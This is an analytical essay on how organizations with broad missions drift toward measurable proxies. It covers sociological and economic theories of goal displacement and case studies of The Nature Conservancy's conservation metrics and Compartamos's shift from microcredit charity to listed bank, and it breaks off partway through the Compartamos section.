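# How organizations with broad missions come to pursue what they can measure

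## Why organizations with broad missions end up pursuing what they can count

Goal displacement is the process by which a means, a rule or a measure becomes the end that an organization pursues. Sociologists first described it in political parties and government offices in the early twentieth century. Economists later modeled part of it mathematically, and accounting researchers have produced a version of it in experiments. Organizations are especially prone to it when they can't measure whether they are achieving their purpose. Foundations, research charities, some companies and a few developers of artificial intelligence say they exist to benefit the public, or all of humanity. Nobody can measure that benefit from one quarter to the next, so the people who run these organizations usually guide their decisions by money raised, users, rankings or test scores.

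University grades are a familiar example. If a university exists to pass knowledge from teachers to students, grades serve that purpose by motivating students and showing both sides how the teaching is going. But graduate schools, employers and parents see the grades and rarely the knowledge. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, first published in 1975, Kerr (1995) observes that students respond with files of old examinations, bought term papers and plagiarism, and calls this a rational response to what the system rewards. This can happen even if nobody at the university prefers grades to learning.

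A grade is a proxy measure, something countable that people use to stand for an aim they cannot count directly. Every large organization needs some proxies. Scholars have given several explanations of how a proxy can come to determine an organization's decisions even when everyone recognizes it as a proxy. They disagree about whether anyone has to behave badly for the proxy to replace the aim.

### Official and operative goals

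An organization's official goal is the purpose it states in its charter, mission statement or tax filing. Its operative goal is the purpose it pursues in practice, as shown by its budgets, promotions and hard choices. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of operative goals in 1961. He complained that researchers had studied morale, turnover and supervision at length but had said comparatively little about what organizations were trying to do. He advised looking for an organization's goals in its operating policies.

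Perrow also proposed a way to predict which goals an organization will pursue. An organization has to secure capital, legitimacy (acceptance by the society around it), skills and coordination. Its technology and stage of growth determine which of these tasks matters most. Whoever can handle that task gains power, and the distribution of power then limits the organization's choice of goals. His main illustration was the voluntary general hospital. One can imagine such a hospital depending on wealthy trustees while it needs a building and on its specialists once it has one, even though its charter commits it to caring for the sick in both periods.

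Official goals are deliberately vague. Kerr, who borrows the distinction between official and operative goals, gives the example "All Americans are entitled to health care", which offends nobody. An operative version would have to specify where the money comes from and which other goals lose out, and then people would object. In management course notes such as UNC's *Goals, Strategies & Effectiveness*, official goals provide legitimacy, while operative goals direct employees and supply the criteria for judging their performance.

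Any organization that does something specific has already narrowed its charter, so a gap between its official goal and its activity is little evidence of mission drift by itself. Mission drift occurs when an organization's activity moves away from its official goal, often towards whatever attracts funding. Showing this requires comparing the organization's earlier and later activity.

### Leaders, rules and intangible aims

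The oldest explanation, from the German-born sociologist Robert Michels, concerns leaders. His 1911 study of European socialist parties took the German Social Democrats as its main case. A party that means to overturn the existing order needs members, funds, newspapers and full-time officials. Most members lack the skill and time to run all this, so a small group ends up doing it permanently. Michels called this concentration of power the iron law of oligarchy. The officials' salaries and social position depend on the party's survival. Militant action could provoke the state into crushing the party, so they postpone it and look after the membership rolls and the party machine, although revolution remains in the programme.

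The sociologist S. D. Clark found something similar in the Salvation Army in Canada. As the Army became better at attracting members and funds, its leaders gave more and more attention to maintaining the organization. It gave up evangelical work in parts of the country where local donations could not support a chapter, though people there presumably needed the work as much as anyone else.

Michels's account requires leaders with something to lose. In a 1940 essay reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) describes conscientious officials who produce much the same result by following their training. A bureaucracy works only if its officials behave reliably, so it teaches them to respect the rules and reinforces the lesson with pensions, graded careers and promotion by seniority. To be safe, it instils more respect than the work requires, as an engineer adds a margin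 when designing the supports of a bridge. The officials then become attached to the rules themselves rather than to their purpose. In Merton's phrase, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". The officials apply the rules even in cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization authorities held that the Antarctic voyage had broken his residence, although he had sailed under the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, to a region that Americans had explored and claimed. They explained that they had no power to decide the international question of whether the base there was American soil, and it is hard to identify an official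 who did anything wrong.

Merton attributed such rigidity more to pride of craft than to vested interests. He argued that people identify with the way they work and resent changes that others impose. His argument about rules also applies to measures, since a measure is a kind of rule about what to count, how, and by when. Staff who have become good at producing a number will tend to defend it.

Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, argued that intangible goals are easier to displace than tangible ones, and a mission to benefit humanity is about as intangible as a goal can be. A public agency building a bridge can waste money and create needless paperwork, but people will notice if the bridge is never built. They are less likely to notice if an agency fails to improve community life, because there is no set date by which the improvement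 should appear. An intangible goal also gives staff little guidance about what to do next and gives their superiors little basis for criticizing the results. People therefore adopt tangible subordinate goals, such as membership, budget or activities completed, as The Nature Conservancy, an American land charity, did with dollars and acres. Without an independent measure of the original goal, people have no clear way to tell that it has been replaced.

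### Decoupling, and funders who need results they can read

The pressures described so far come mostly from inside organizations. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) looked at pressure from outside. The prevailing theories held that organizations adopt formal structures, such as departments, plans and written procedures, because these coordinate the work. But field researchers kept finding rules that staff broke and decisions that nobody carried out. Meyer and Rowan therefore asked why organizations had so many formal structures if the structures did not coordinate much.

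Meyer and Rowan's answer was legitimacy. Laws, professions, schools and public opinion supply ideas of what a proper organization should have, and an organization that adopts them gains acceptance, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not they improve its work. For example, once safety or pollution has become a public issue with its own professionals, organizations add safety and environmental programmes. Using an accepted technique also shows responsibility and helps protect an organization from claims of negligence. Yet conforming fully to these outside expectations often conflicts with working efficiently. Organizations cope by separating their formal structure from their daily work, and by relying on "a logic of confidence and good faith" rather than inspection.

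That is decoupling in its original sense, a gap between formal policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed the research that followed and argued that scholars had concentrated on the wrong gap. Demands for accountability and transparency now push organizations to do what their policies require. In their view, the more common and more serious problem is a gap between means and ends, in which an organization faithfully carries out practices that have little to do with its purpose. For example, a charity might train the 500 teachers it promised to train, and have the attendance sheets to prove it, while the pupils read no better than before.

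The difference matters to anyone who checks on organizations. An auditor can find a gap between policy and practice by comparing the manual with the work, but that audit would give the teacher-training charity full marks. To find the second gap, someone has to look at the pupils and know whether the training caused any change. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for this shift in research on corporate social responsibility, from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying what the programmes do for society and the environment.

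When organizations monitor and evaluate activities whose connection to their goals is unclear, Bromley and Powell expect internal structures to become more complex, reform to continue without end, and money and time often to move away from the core goals. Their argument is based on a review of existing studies, so it does not establish how often this happens. But the mechanism is plausible, because if nobody can tell whether an activity works, a request for better evidence leads to more reporting on the activity, and the organization has to pay someone to write the reports.

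Much of the demand for such reporting comes from funders. A shop's customers judge the goods they pay for, but at a distant clinic funded by donors, the patients do not pay and the donors never meet them. The donors therefore need evidence that makes sense to someone who has not seen the clinic and has other applications to consider. A count of vaccinations meets that requirement, while a nurse's opinion that the village is in better shape than last year mostly does not. Kerr describes the same asymmetry among professors, who sensibly concentrate on research because other universities can readily assess a list of publications, whereas a record of good teaching is harder to document and much less transferable.

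Dependence on funders can shift a whole field towards measurable work even if no director changes what they do. If money goes to the charities whose results are easiest to measure, those charities grow and others shrink. In practice directors also adapt. When people change their behaviour because they are being measured or ranked, this is called reactivity. In aid programmes, field staff can keep producing indicators and donors can keep requesting them even when both distrust them, because the next grant depends on them.

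### Mistaking the measure for the aim

The director of the teacher-training charity would readily agree that trained teachers are not the same as literate pupils. But people sometimes lose that distinction and treat a measure as if it were the thing it represents, a tendency called surrogation. For example, a manager told to improve customer satisfaction comes to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction.

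In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term "surrogation" for the tendency to treat a measure of a strategic aim as the aim itself. They ran two experiments on how pay affects this tendency, comparing managers paid on a single measure of an aim with managers paid on several measures of the same aim. They predicted more surrogation with a single measure, drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people asked about something hard to assess often answer an easier question without noticing. Managers paid on one measure may judge how they are doing on that measure instead of on the aim, while those paid on several, which may disagree, will find it harder to forget that none of them is the aim.

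As predicted, surrogation was most common when participants were paid on a single measure and less common when they were paid on several. The desire for money did not fully explain it. Choi and colleagues found that surrogation persisted after they removed the incentive, and when they changed the incentive so that maximizing the measure left participants worse off.

Later experiments suggest that pay makes surrogation worse but is not necessary for it. Paul Black and colleagues found that people can start to surrogate on a measure just from being shown it. In a follow-up by the original team, managers who had chosen the strategy themselves surrogated less, but taking part in the deliberations did not seem to have the same effect. Jeremiah Bentley also found less surrogation among people who could explain their decisions in words.

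Experiments like these are good evidence that the way people are paid affects how they think about a measure, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is. A conservation biologist with twenty years in the field may be much less likely to confuse a measure with the strategy behind it than a participant who learned of the strategy that afternoon, though long experience could also make the confusion more likely. Adding measures reduced surrogation but did not eliminate it. A charity that replaces one fundraising target with five presumably gains little, because all five still measure fundraising.

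### The arithmetic of divided attention

A measure can also do damage when everyone understands it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) uses as its main example a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they thought teachers would otherwise neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach what the tests covered. Standard economic models included only one task, which made the supporters' case look stronger. When a worker has two tasks, paying for performance on one also draws attention away from the other.

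Suppose a charity's staff have 10 days to divide between f days of fundraising and h days of field work, and the value they produce for the mission is √(f·h). Neither activity then achieves anything without the other. Trustees and donors can count the fundraising, but they cannot see the value produced for the mission.

Staff who care only for the mission choose f = 5 and h = 5, for a value of √25 = 5. Now suppose that bonuses, praise or next year's budget lead them to weigh a day of fundraising equally with a unit of mission value. They maximize

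f + √(f·h).

Substituting h = 10 − f and setting the derivative to zero gives f − 5 = √(f(10 − f)). Squaring both sides gives 2f² − 20f + 25 = 0, and the solution that satisfies the original equation is f = 5 + 5/√2, or about 8.54 days. Field work drops to 1.46 days. Measured output rises by 71%, and mission value falls from 5 to about 3.54, a loss of 29%. This happens even though the staff care about the mission as much as before, because they now also care about measured output.

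The size of the loss depends on how heavily the measure weighs. If w is the weight on each day of fundraising, the staff maximize w·f + √(f·h), and the same calculation gives these results:

| Weight on fundraising (w) | Days of fundraising | Days of field work | Change in measured output | Mission value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | none | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 5.50 | 4.50 | +10% | 4.98 |
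| 0.5 | 7.24 | 2.76 | +45% | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8.54 | 1.46 | +71% | 3.54 |
| 2 | 9.47 | 0.53 | +89% | 2.24 |

In the second row, a light emphasis on fundraising raises the measured output by 10% and lowers mission value by about half of one percent, because mission value changes little near the best split. A sensible board could approve that, see good results, and approve a little more the following year. Each further increase lowers mission value by more than the one before, and the accounts don't show the loss.

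In Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model, the losses are greater because the worker has no stake in the outcome. They imagine a homeowner who hires a contractor. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and without these the job is worth nothing. The contractor is willing to put in a certain amount of time for a fixed wage and, having no preference between tasks, will divide that time as the owner asks. But if the owner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, the contractor moves all attention to speed, and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk. In the charity, staff on commission with no interest in the mission would spend all 10 days on fundraising, for a mission value of √(10·0) = 0. The losses in the table are only partial because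 the staff there care about the mission.

All this assumes that the tasks compete for the same time. In a more general version of the model, the best rate of pay for the measured task depends on the quantity

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂.

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more work on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task makes doing more of the other more burdensome for the worker, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. When work on one task makes the other harder, C₁₂ is positive and the second term reduces the reward. If that term is large enough, the employer would do best to penalize the measured output, even though it is useful. When work on one task makes the other easier, as might happen when donors join a field visit, C₁₂ is negative and the case for rewarding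 the measured task is stronger.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite electronic components companies as evidence. Some of these companies employ their own salespeople in one district and use independent agents in another. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how difficult managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants do nearly the same job and typically get no explicit incentive pay. These patterns fit the theory but do not rule out every other explanation.

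The argument also holds when a funder replaces the employer and a whole charity replaces the worker, but the remedies are harder to apply. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong incentives for the first do not draw effort from the second. A charity can do this by setting up a fundraising department. But the fundraisers and the field staff still draw on one budget, and only the fundraisers can show in numbers what they did with their share.

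### The case for measuring, and a test

Organizations still have reasons to measure their work. An organization that reports only its intentions cannot be shown to have failed. Kerr notes that companies seldom evaluate their own management programmes properly, largely because the evaluators would be the people who introduced the programmes, and they prefer to collect anecdotes of success. A charity without numbers may be tempted to do the same. Its mission may give way to the founder's enthusiasms or to whatever work the staff most enjoy, and outsiders would have even less chance of finding out. The fixed wage in the contractor example works only because the contractor then does what the owner asks, which is a generous assumption. In a large body of research, specific, challenging goals also raise performance. Critics mostly accept this finding but object to side effects such as cheating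 and neglect of whatever the goal leaves out.

The case for pursuing revenue in particular is stronger than critics of commercial charities tend to allow, because money is a means to most missions. The formula √(f·h) already reflects this, since a charity that does no fundraising achieves nothing. Suppose the staff start with 2 days of fundraising and 8 of field work, for a mission value of √16 = 4. Moving to 5 days of each raises the value to 5, so this shift is not displacement. If they then move to 8 days of fundraising and 2 of field work, the value falls back to 4, even though fundraising has quadrupled since the start. An outsider who sees only f cannot tell that the first three added days of fundraising helped the mission and the last three harmed it.

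Growth in a measure such as revenue is therefore poor evidence of whether an organization is pursuing the measure or its mission. Leaders' statements are also poor evidence, because leaders will say that growth serves the mission and may well believe it. An organization devoted to its mission will look like one devoted to its revenue until a decision would raise one and lower the other. Judging which one an organization puts first therefore requires knowing its stated mission and the measure that guided its decisions, then finding an occasion when the two required different actions and a record of what the organization did.

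An organization's choice between its mission and its measure reveals more about its priorities when more is at stake. A charity that turns down a small gift from a disreputable donor shows less commitment to its mission than one that turns down a third of its budget. An organization can also remove the conflict by rewriting its mission to fit the measure, in which case the decision to examine is the rewriting. Kerr also raises the possibility, which he classes as hypocrisy, that the people who set the rewards are sometimes getting exactly the behaviour they want, whatever they claim to hope for. In that case the measure hasn't displaced the official goal, because that goal never guided the organization. Outsiders often can't distinguish this from honest drift, and the difference matters little in practice to someone who gave money or trust because of the official goal.

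Published cases also tend to overstate how often organizations sacrifice their missions for their numbers. Such a sacrifice may lead to a lawsuit, a newspaper investigation or a resignation letter, while a decision to decline a profitable project because it would do harm may leave only a line in the minutes of a meeting. Documented cases of organizations giving up something substantial for their missions therefore deserve more weight than their number would suggest.

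## The Nature Conservancy: counting dollars and acres

The Nature Conservancy, an American charity that protects land and water, is the largest private conservation organization in the world. For decades its managers judged it by how much money it raised each year and how many acres it protected. In the early 1990s they began to accept that species were declining on land they had counted as protected, and they looked for a better measure.

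The fullest account of what happened comes from insiders. *Measuring what matters in nonprofits* (Sawhill and Williamson, 2001) appeared in the journal of the consultancy McKinsey. John Sawhill was the Conservancy's president until his death in May 2000, and had also been a director at McKinsey. David Williamson was the Conservancy's director of communications. Both had reasons to present the reform as a success, and McKinsey had reasons to want a method that other charities could adopt, so the failures they admit to are easier to believe than the success they report.

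### How acres became the measure

Sawhill and Williamson write that the Conservancy had a clear mission for 50 years, which was to save the places where rare species live and so maintain the variety of plant and animal life. But *The evolving linkage between conservation science and practice at The Nature Conservancy* (Kareiva, Groves and Marvier, 2014) reports that plant ecologists founded the charity in 1951 to preserve natural areas for scientific study. Two of these three authors also worked there. The Conservancy made its first acquisition in 1955, 60 acres of river gorge on the border of New York and Connecticut. During the 1960s, finance and business people took over the leadership from volunteer scientists. In an interview about *Nature's Keepers*, his history of the Conservancy, Bill Birchard recalls a former Navy treasurer who joined around 1968 and told the staff that he didn't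 know the difference between conservation and conversation, and didn't care.

When Robert Jenkins became the Conservancy's first staff scientist in 1970, he found everyone "totally wrapped up with land acquisition, fund-raising and deal-making". Within a few years he had persuaded the Conservancy to adopt "preservation of natural diversity" as its mission. Buying land, which it was already doing, was only one means to that goal. Staff called their strategy of raising cash to buy raw land "bucks and acres", according to The Seattle Times' *Corporate ties enrich, entangle Nature Conservancy* (2003), part of a Washington Post investigation. The phrase later became the name of the measurement system too.

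Sawhill and Williamson say managers liked counting dollars and acres because they knew exactly how headquarters would judge their programmes. They add that the board liked buying land because it set the Conservancy apart from other environmental groups, and that donors could easily understand a sum raised and an area saved. Acres were also a fairly good proxy for conservation, because the Conservancy chose what to buy using inventories of where rare species lived, which Jenkins and state agencies built from 1974. In *Why conservation matters and what we can do about it*, a speech he had given in Maine in August 1994, Sawhill (1995) said the Conservancy would not try to save a beautiful place unless rare species lived there.

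Both numbers rose for thirty years. Membership went from 28,000 in 1971 to just over a million in 1999. The Seattle Times reported that in the 1980s alone, revenue grew from $58 million to $222 million and the staff from 77 to 933. By the time Sawhill and Williamson's article appeared, the Conservancy had protected 12 million acres in the United States and more abroad, and had 1.1 million members and $780 million in annual revenue. High Country News' *Remembering an establishment revolutionary*, an obituary of Sawhill, gives the same membership and revenue but puts the Conservancy's own holdings at 1.3 million acres. The two land figures are compatible because the Conservancy hands much of its land to governments and local trusts and protects other land through agreements with the owners, and "protected" covered all of these arrangements.

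### Turtles and mussels

The Conservancy bought property around Schenob Brook in Massachusetts to protect the remaining bog turtles. Within several years there were fewer turtles, because activities outside the preserve were affecting the water they needed. Sawhill and Williamson do not say how many turtles were lost or what the activities were.

The old system could not register any of this. The purchase had raised the totals for money and land, and neither total fell when the number of turtles did. The system also gave no credit for fixing the problem. If a manager spent a year persuading landowners upstream to keep the water clean, the Conservancy would own no more land, and donors might well prefer to pay for a new preserve. A manager who wanted good numbers would have done better to buy the next parcel and leave the brook alone. This is the multitask problem again, because the work the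 turtles needed was not measured.

Sawhill's 1994 speech contains a better documented case. In 1983 the Conservancy bought Pendleton Island, in Virginia's Clinch River, where the shoals supported about 45 species of freshwater mussel. By 1994, 10 of those species had disappeared from the site, three more were thought to be extinct, and another 14 had been added to the endangered list. Mussels feed by filtering water, so a chemical spill or farm runoff 50 miles upstream could kill them as surely as digging up the riverbed. Sawhill told the audience that "many of our lifeboats have sprung leaks," though earlier in the speech he had congratulated the Maine chapter on passing 100,000 acres.

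These two sites show that a preserve could fail at its purpose while both headline numbers improved, and that the Conservancy's president knew this at least two years before it changed its measures. They are only two of some 1,500 sites, and Sawhill chose them to argue for a change of strategy he already favoured, so they do not show how often preserves were failing.

Counting donations, the "bucks", had a separate fault because, as Sawhill and Williamson concede, it favoured projects that appealed to donors, whether or not they advanced the mission. Birchard says the Conservancy had broken its fundraising bottleneck in the 1970s by making each state programme raise its own money. One manager who moved to Washington to start the international programme found $1,000 in his budget and was given a list of people to ask for more. This approach raised money very well. But most people prefer to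 give to places they know, and Birchard says the Conservancy kept reorganizing itself to try to move money from those places to the parts of the world where more species were at risk.

### The family of measures

The Conservancy changed its strategy before it changed its measures. In 1991 it began a campaign to protect 75 large ecosystems, working with the farmers, towns and companies around its preserves as well as buying land. The number of acres protected was a poor measure of this work, and in 1996 the Conservancy decided to abandon "bucks and acres". It then spent several years on alternatives, including one with 98 metrics. Sawhill and Williamson don't explain what went wrong with that one.

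What it settled on was a "family of measures" with three branches:

| Kind of measure | What it tracks | Examples at the Conservancy |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Whether the organization can get things done | Membership, growth in private fundraising, public funding for conservation projects, market share |
| Activity | Whether staff are carrying out the programme | Projects launched, sites protected |
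| Impact | Whether the mission is advancing | Health of biodiversity at a site, reduction of threats to it |

Sawhill and Williamson acknowledge that the first two branches are much like the old bucks and acres. The reform therefore kept the old measures and added a third kind. To measure biodiversity health, staff compared the condition of a site's plants and animals with a baseline from earlier scientific surveys. To measure threats, they rated dangers such as invasive species, road building and housing development. At Schenob Brook, the health measure should have shown that the turtles were declining, and the threat measure should have drawn attention to the water.

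The Conservancy published ratings for 62 American sites in 2000, and Sawhill and Williamson called the results mixed. Publishing them is to the Conservancy's credit, because a charity that only wanted to look good would have chosen a different measure. But the Conservancy's own staff did the rating, and we can't tell from the ratings alone whether anyone's budget or promotion depended on them. Staff who had spent their careers raising money and closing deals could still do well on the two categories of measures that covered that work.

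### Three ways to measure a mission

Sawhill and Williamson also studied 20 leading American nonprofits and concluded that a nonprofit can measure success at its mission in three ways, each with a trade-off.

A charity can narrow its mission until it can count progress directly. Goodwill Industries aims to raise people out of poverty through work, so it counts the people it trains and places in jobs. But a narrower mission leaves some goals out, and a charity may end up treating symptoms because it can count them. America's Second Harvest, a food charity, measured itself by the food it collected and distributed until it broadened its mission to ending hunger. It then had to judge itself by national hunger statistics and opinion surveys, over which it had far less control.

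A charity can also pay for research into whether its activity produces the benefit, and then count the activity. Jumpstart, a charity that taught early literacy to poor four-year-olds, had studies showing that its pupils started kindergarten better prepared than similar children outside the programme. After that it could count pupils. This is the most convincing of the three approaches when the research is good, but it is expensive, and the finding holds only for the programme that was studied. If the charity expands quickly with less experienced teachers, the count of pupils will rise even if the new pupils benefit less. The research may also be weak. The Girl Scouts commissioned a study which found that former members became more successful and responsible citizens than other women, but the study did not account for the possibility that girls who join would have done well anyway.

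The Conservancy chose the third way, setting small local goals that would add up to the larger one. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation did the same with nine indicators of the bay's health, such as water clarity and dissolved oxygen, for which government agencies already collected the data. This approach loses the connection between the local goals and the larger one. Sawhill and Williamson say that if the Conservancy succeeds in all its project areas, it will have a lasting, positive impact on biodiversity. A paragraph earlier, they say that its effect on global biodiversity is modest at best and perhaps imperceptible, because deforestation and climate change matter so much more. Both can be true, but then the Conservancy could succeed at every site while its mission failed nearly everywhere else.

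*Measuring social change* (Ebrahim, 2019) makes a respectable case that some charities should not try to measure outcomes. It argues that what an organization should measure depends on how well it understands cause and effect and how much control it has over the result. An ambulance service knows what good emergency care is but cannot control its patients' later health, so it should measure the speed and quality of its service. Counting acres could be defended on similar grounds, since the Conservancy controls what it buys but not the river. However, this defence requires a reliable link between buying land and saving species, and Pendleton Island was evidence that the link was weaker than the Conservancy had supposed.

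### After the reform

Some evidence suggests that the new approach changed decisions. The Conservancy drew up scientific plans identifying the most important places in each ecological region, and Kareiva and colleagues cite an analysis that found 86% of the properties the Conservancy acquired were in those places. They say its investments had been largely opportunistic before the plans.

Outside reporters were less impressed with the Conservancy. The Washington Post series of May 2003 reported that corporate donations had risen from $1.8 million in 1993 to $225 million in 2002, so dropping "bucks" as a measure had evidently not made the Conservancy less eager for money. The Post also reported, in a passage quoted in PR Watch's *Nature Conservancy Rakes in Corporate Cash*, that the Conservancy had logged forests and had drilled for natural gas under the last breeding ground of an endangered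 bird. Revenue and mission plainly conflict in a decision like the drilling. Birchard, a Conservancy member and donor who spent most of a year researching the organization after the series appeared, concluded that it was well run and had made mistakes, and pointed out that the reporters had found no fraud.

In 2004 the Conservancy's president asked its scientists for a new overall goal, and they proposed protecting 10% of every major type of habitat on Earth by 2015. Progress would still be measured by area, but more carefully, because extra forest could not make up for missing grassland. The goal led the Conservancy to open programmes in Argentina and Mongolia, which have the largest intact grasslands left. The Conservancy remained weak at measuring results. Kareiva and colleagues (2014) report that managers were reluctant to pay for monitoring, which some saw as a waste of money. They also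 cite a Conservancy-led study of 1,788 protected areas in Latin America, which found that 45% had suffered degradation or deforestation between 2004 and 2009.

The present goals run to 2030. The Nature Conservancy's *Our Goals for 2030* lists six:

- avoiding or storing 3 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide a year
- helping 100 million people at severe risk from climate-related emergencies
- conserving 4 billion hectares of ocean
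- conserving 650 million hectares of land
- conserving 1 million kilometres of rivers and 30 million hectares of lakes and wetlands
- supporting 45 million local stewards of land and water

None of these goals is a number of species or the condition of a population. Area is again the main measure, alongside carbon and people. The rules for counting are also broader than when the Conservancy measured bucks and acres. According to the Arizona chapter's page about the Nature Conservancy's *2030 goals*, land counts if the Conservancy's work has protected it, improved its management or kept it from conversion to other uses. *Together, we find a way* (Levi, 2026), a conference abstract by a Conservancy scientist, puts progress at 17.3% of the river goal and 51.1% of the goal for lakes and wetlands. These figures include work by partners and indirect influence on policy.

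The Nature Conservancy's *One Future Campaign Impact Report* (2026) attributes 25% progress towards its ocean goal to electronic monitoring in one major Indian Ocean fishery, which means putting cameras, GPS and sensors on fishing boats. A quarter of the goal is a billion hectares, about 200 times the 12 million acres that the Conservancy had protected in the United States by 2001. Monitoring may do a lot of good, since it can discourage illegal fishing and reduce accidental catches of turtles and sharks, but having a monitored boat cross a hectare of ocean is a very different achievement from buying a hectare of bog for its turtles. The report also estimates that 20 such programmes could cover 3.3 billion hectares by 2030. If the Conservancy counts them all the same way, electronic monitoring could account for more than four-fifths of its ocean goal.

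The Nature Conservancy's revenue has kept growing too, passing $2 billion for the first time, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The organization is also running a campaign to raise $12 billion by the end of the decade. By March 2026, about a third of the way through its term, the campaign had reached 46% of its target.

The Nature Conservancy's *30x30*, a page on the international target of protecting 30% of the planet by 2030, acknowledges that the effectiveness of many existing protected areas is in doubt, which is the objection to counting area. But governments have adopted that target as a percentage of area, so a charity that wants to influence them has good reason to use the same units. Area also matters because most of what the Conservancy wants to save needs habitat.

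The mission statement has changed as well. The version that The Nature Conservancy (2009) printed in a Washington State magazine was still to preserve the plants, animals and natural communities that represent the diversity of life, "by protecting the lands and waters they need to survive". By 2014 the mission was "to conserve the lands and waters on which all life depends". Protecting land and water had been the means and was now the goal. Hectares are a much better measure of the new mission than of the old one, though the change may only reflect the Conservancy's growing interest in what nature does for people, which Kareiva and colleagues describe at length.

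Meanwhile, field staff in Massachusetts have continued to count bog turtles. From the late 1990s, they cleared trees and invasive plants and burned vegetation to keep the habitat open, according to The Nature Conservancy's *The Search for America's Tiniest Turtles* (2024). Research that began in 2008 compared two sites, according to The Nature Conservancy's *Stories in Massachusetts*. The site with the most habitat management had a stable population, while the other, which had trouble with invasive plants and flooding from beaver dams, was losing adults. By 2021, researchers thought the turtles might be moving towards recovery, New England Public Media (2021) reported. Bog turtles can live for 60 years or more, so a population could probably keep most of its adults for decades after its young had stopped surviving. The surveyors therefore look for young turtles too. A total of protected acres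 would not show the difference between the two sites, because an acre at either one adds the same amount.

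## Compartamos: a poverty charity that became a listed bank

Microcredit is lending in very small amounts, usually without collateral, to people ordinary banks turn away. Its promoters expected poor borrowers, most of them women, to put the money into small businesses and earn their way out of poverty. Microlenders counted borrowers, assuming that loans would reduce poverty, much as the Nature Conservancy had counted acres in the belief that protecting land would protect species.

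Compartamos began in 1990 as a project of a Mexican charity. In April 2007 its shareholders sold 30% of it on the Mexican stock exchange for about 250 times what they had paid. The sale started a long argument about whether a lender could earn that much from poor women and still serve them. Neither side had good evidence on whether the loans made anyone less poor.

### What microlenders could count

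*Microcredit Impacts* (Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) describes how the bank's main loan works. Groups of 10 to 50 women agree on how much each member may borrow, guarantee one another's debts, and repay in 16 weekly instalments. If one woman cannot pay, the others usually cover for her, because nobody in a group with arrears can get another loan. Groups that pay on time qualify for larger loans and lower rates. The group does much of the bank's usual checking and collecting, and only about 1% of loans end in default.

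Any lender has to know how many people borrow from it, how many repay and whether it makes a profit. Finding out whether its clients have become less poor means following households for years and comparing them with similar households that did not borrow. Funders also had good reason to care about profit, because aid money was limited and a lender that covered its costs could raise money from banks and investors and reach many more people. *What Would Leland Stanford Do?* (Lewis, 2007) cites "Donors Succeed by Making Themselves Obsolete", a 2005 case study of Compartamos by CGAP, a policy body for microfinance.

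The resulting measures appear in InSight's *Oferta Pública Inicial de Banco Compartamos* (2007), an account of the share sale from Accion, an American nonprofit that was one of the sellers. Its overview of the bank lists the number of branches, staff and clients, the percentage of clients who are women, the percentage of loans overdue, the return on equity and several other figures. The figure closest to a measure of poverty is the average loan size relative to Mexico's income per person.

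Supporters often treated repayment as evidence that clients benefited. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported in 2008 that the bank's defenders pointed to its growth and its 99% repayment rate. CGAP (2007) thought that clients probably benefited, since they kept coming back and paid on time. But it acknowledged that Compartamos, like most microlenders, had never compared borrowers with non-borrowers on a large scale, and that nobody would accept demand for cigarettes as proof that they benefit smokers. Group lending makes repayment even harder to interpret. If a woman's neighbours cover her instalment, or she borrows elsewhere to pay it, the bank still records the loan as repaid on time.

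### From village loans to the stock exchange

Compartamos grew out of Gente Nueva, a youth organization that had run health and food programmes in poor Mexican communities since 1982. It made its first loans in the southern states of Oaxaca and Chiapas. Between 1990 and 2000 it received $4.3 million in grants and near-grants, including $2 million from CGAP.

Mexico suffered a steep devaluation and high inflation in 1995, and Compartamos raised its annual interest rate above 100% so that its loans would still cover their costs. It was still a charity when inflation fell again and its leaders discussed cutting the rate. They had little direct competition and could have cut it, but they kept it high and spent the profit on expansion because they wanted to lend to a million poor Mexican women as soon as possible.

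In 2000 the charity transferred its lending to a new for-profit company in order to raise commercial money. Investors put in about $6 million, and the charity took the largest stake, mainly with grant money. Average annual growth in the number of borrowers rose from 24% to 46%. By the end of 2006 Compartamos had a full banking licence and 617,000 borrowers, nearly ten times as many as in 2000.

In 2007, investors sold shares that had cost them about $1.8 million for about $450 million on CGAP's figures, or $468 million on InSight's. Their investment had grown roughly 256-fold, the equivalent of doubling every year for eight years. The bank itself received none of the money because the shareholders were selling shares they already owned.

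| Shareholder | Stake before | Sold | Stake after | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founding charity | 39.2% | 7.4% | 31.8% | over $100 million |
| Accion | 18.1% | 9.0% | 9.0% | about $135 million |
| International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm | 10.6% | 2.7% | 7.9% | about $40 million |
| Directors, managers and other private investors | 32.2% | 11.0% | 21.2% | over $150 million |

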